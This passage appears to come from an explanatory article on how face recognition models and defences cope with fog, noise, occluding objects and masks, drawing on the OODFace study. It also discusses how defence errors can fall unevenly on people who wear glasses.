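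A strict threshold also makes dodging easier. Several participants in *Adversarial Camouflage* could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint, although most of the tested models still recognised them in the laboratory. The researchers suggest this is because phones use stricter thresholds.

### Fog, noise and things in front of the face

Standard test sets contain mostly clear photographs, so high accuracy on them may not carry over to photographs taken in the rain or with a cheap camera. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this on 19 ordinary models, ten defended models and three commercial services. They used 20 kinds of image corruption, including fog, blur and sensor noise, and ten changes of appearance, including age, expression, pose, make-up and glasses, each at five levels of severity.

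For the ordinary models, average LFW accuracy under corruption was between 84.6% and 95.2%. Changes in appearance reduced accuracy less, to averages between 94.8% and 97.5%. The table compares some defended and undefended models. Guessing would score 50%. "Objects" means random ellipses that hide 5% to 25% of the image.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Gaussian noise | Objects | Average of 20 corruptions |
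|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, undefended | 99.7% | 92.2% | 87.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| ArcFace, TRADES | 94.9% | 59.1% | 81.1% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| ArcFace, PGD-trained | 87.1% | 56.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| Softmax, undefended | 99.5% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Softmax, random resizing | 99.5% | 89.1% | 81.3% | 93.2% | 90.7% |

Adversarial training did not help with ordinary image corruption. In fog, the trained models did little better than guessing. The result for objects is particularly relevant to accessories, because the ellipses carry no adversarial pattern. They lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for the undefended ArcFace model and by 18 for the PGD-trained one. Differences in training data may explain some of this gap, but an adversarially trained model would evidently fail people with something in front of their faces more often than its clean accuracy suggests.

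Filters such as random resizing, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels changed the average by less than half a point. Kang and colleagues also tried three image restorers, which redraw a poor photograph before recognition. These helped greatly with some kinds of noise, but all three lowered accuracy when objects hid part of the face, by 1.2 to 2.0 points on average. This is further evidence that redrawing a face does not always make it easier to recognise.

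Accuracy figures for commercial services can mislead when the services reject some images. Under Gaussian noise, Alibaba's service was 99.2% accurate on the samples it accepted, but it rejected 90% of them, so it answered only about 10% of all samples correctly. Evaluations of defences that refuse suspicious images should therefore report both the rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted images.

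For a physical test, Kang and colleagues made five full-face masks from printed paper, sandstone, paper pulp and silicone. Another person wore them in front of a camera on a robotic arm, and the researchers then applied the corruptions and appearance changes to the video frames. The decline in recognition varied by material and differed from the decline for real faces, which might help a system spot a disguise. But these masks imitate a face and are not cloth masks with an adversarial pattern, so the experiment does not measure resistance to accessory attacks.

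### Who bears the clean errors?

The overall error rate can rise only slightly even when the rate for a minority of users rises sharply. Suppose one user in five wears glasses, and a defence raises the overall rate of false rejections from 1% to 2%. If all the extra errors fall on people in glasses, their rate rises from 1% to 6%, while everyone else's stays at 1%.

Overall clean accuracy does not show how a defence treats people in glasses, and FaceGuard's tests, for example, gave no separate figure for them. *OODFace* tested undefended models on faces with glasses, a fringe or both added digitally, and ArcFace was still 98.7% accurate and FaceNet 94.8%. But its published results for defended models cover only image corruptions, so they don't show how a defence would treat the same glasses.

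*Adversarial Camouflage* reports that, for people who normally wear glasses, accuracy averaged 1.88 points higher in photographs with their glasses on than in photographs without them. Its supplement breaks the results down by demographic group. But the study tested an attack on undefended models, so these figures do not show whether a defence would raise errors for a particular group. To find out, a developer would have to fix one threshold, test the same people with and without the defence, and count false rejections separately for each demographic group and for people wearing ordinary glasses, scarves and medical masks.
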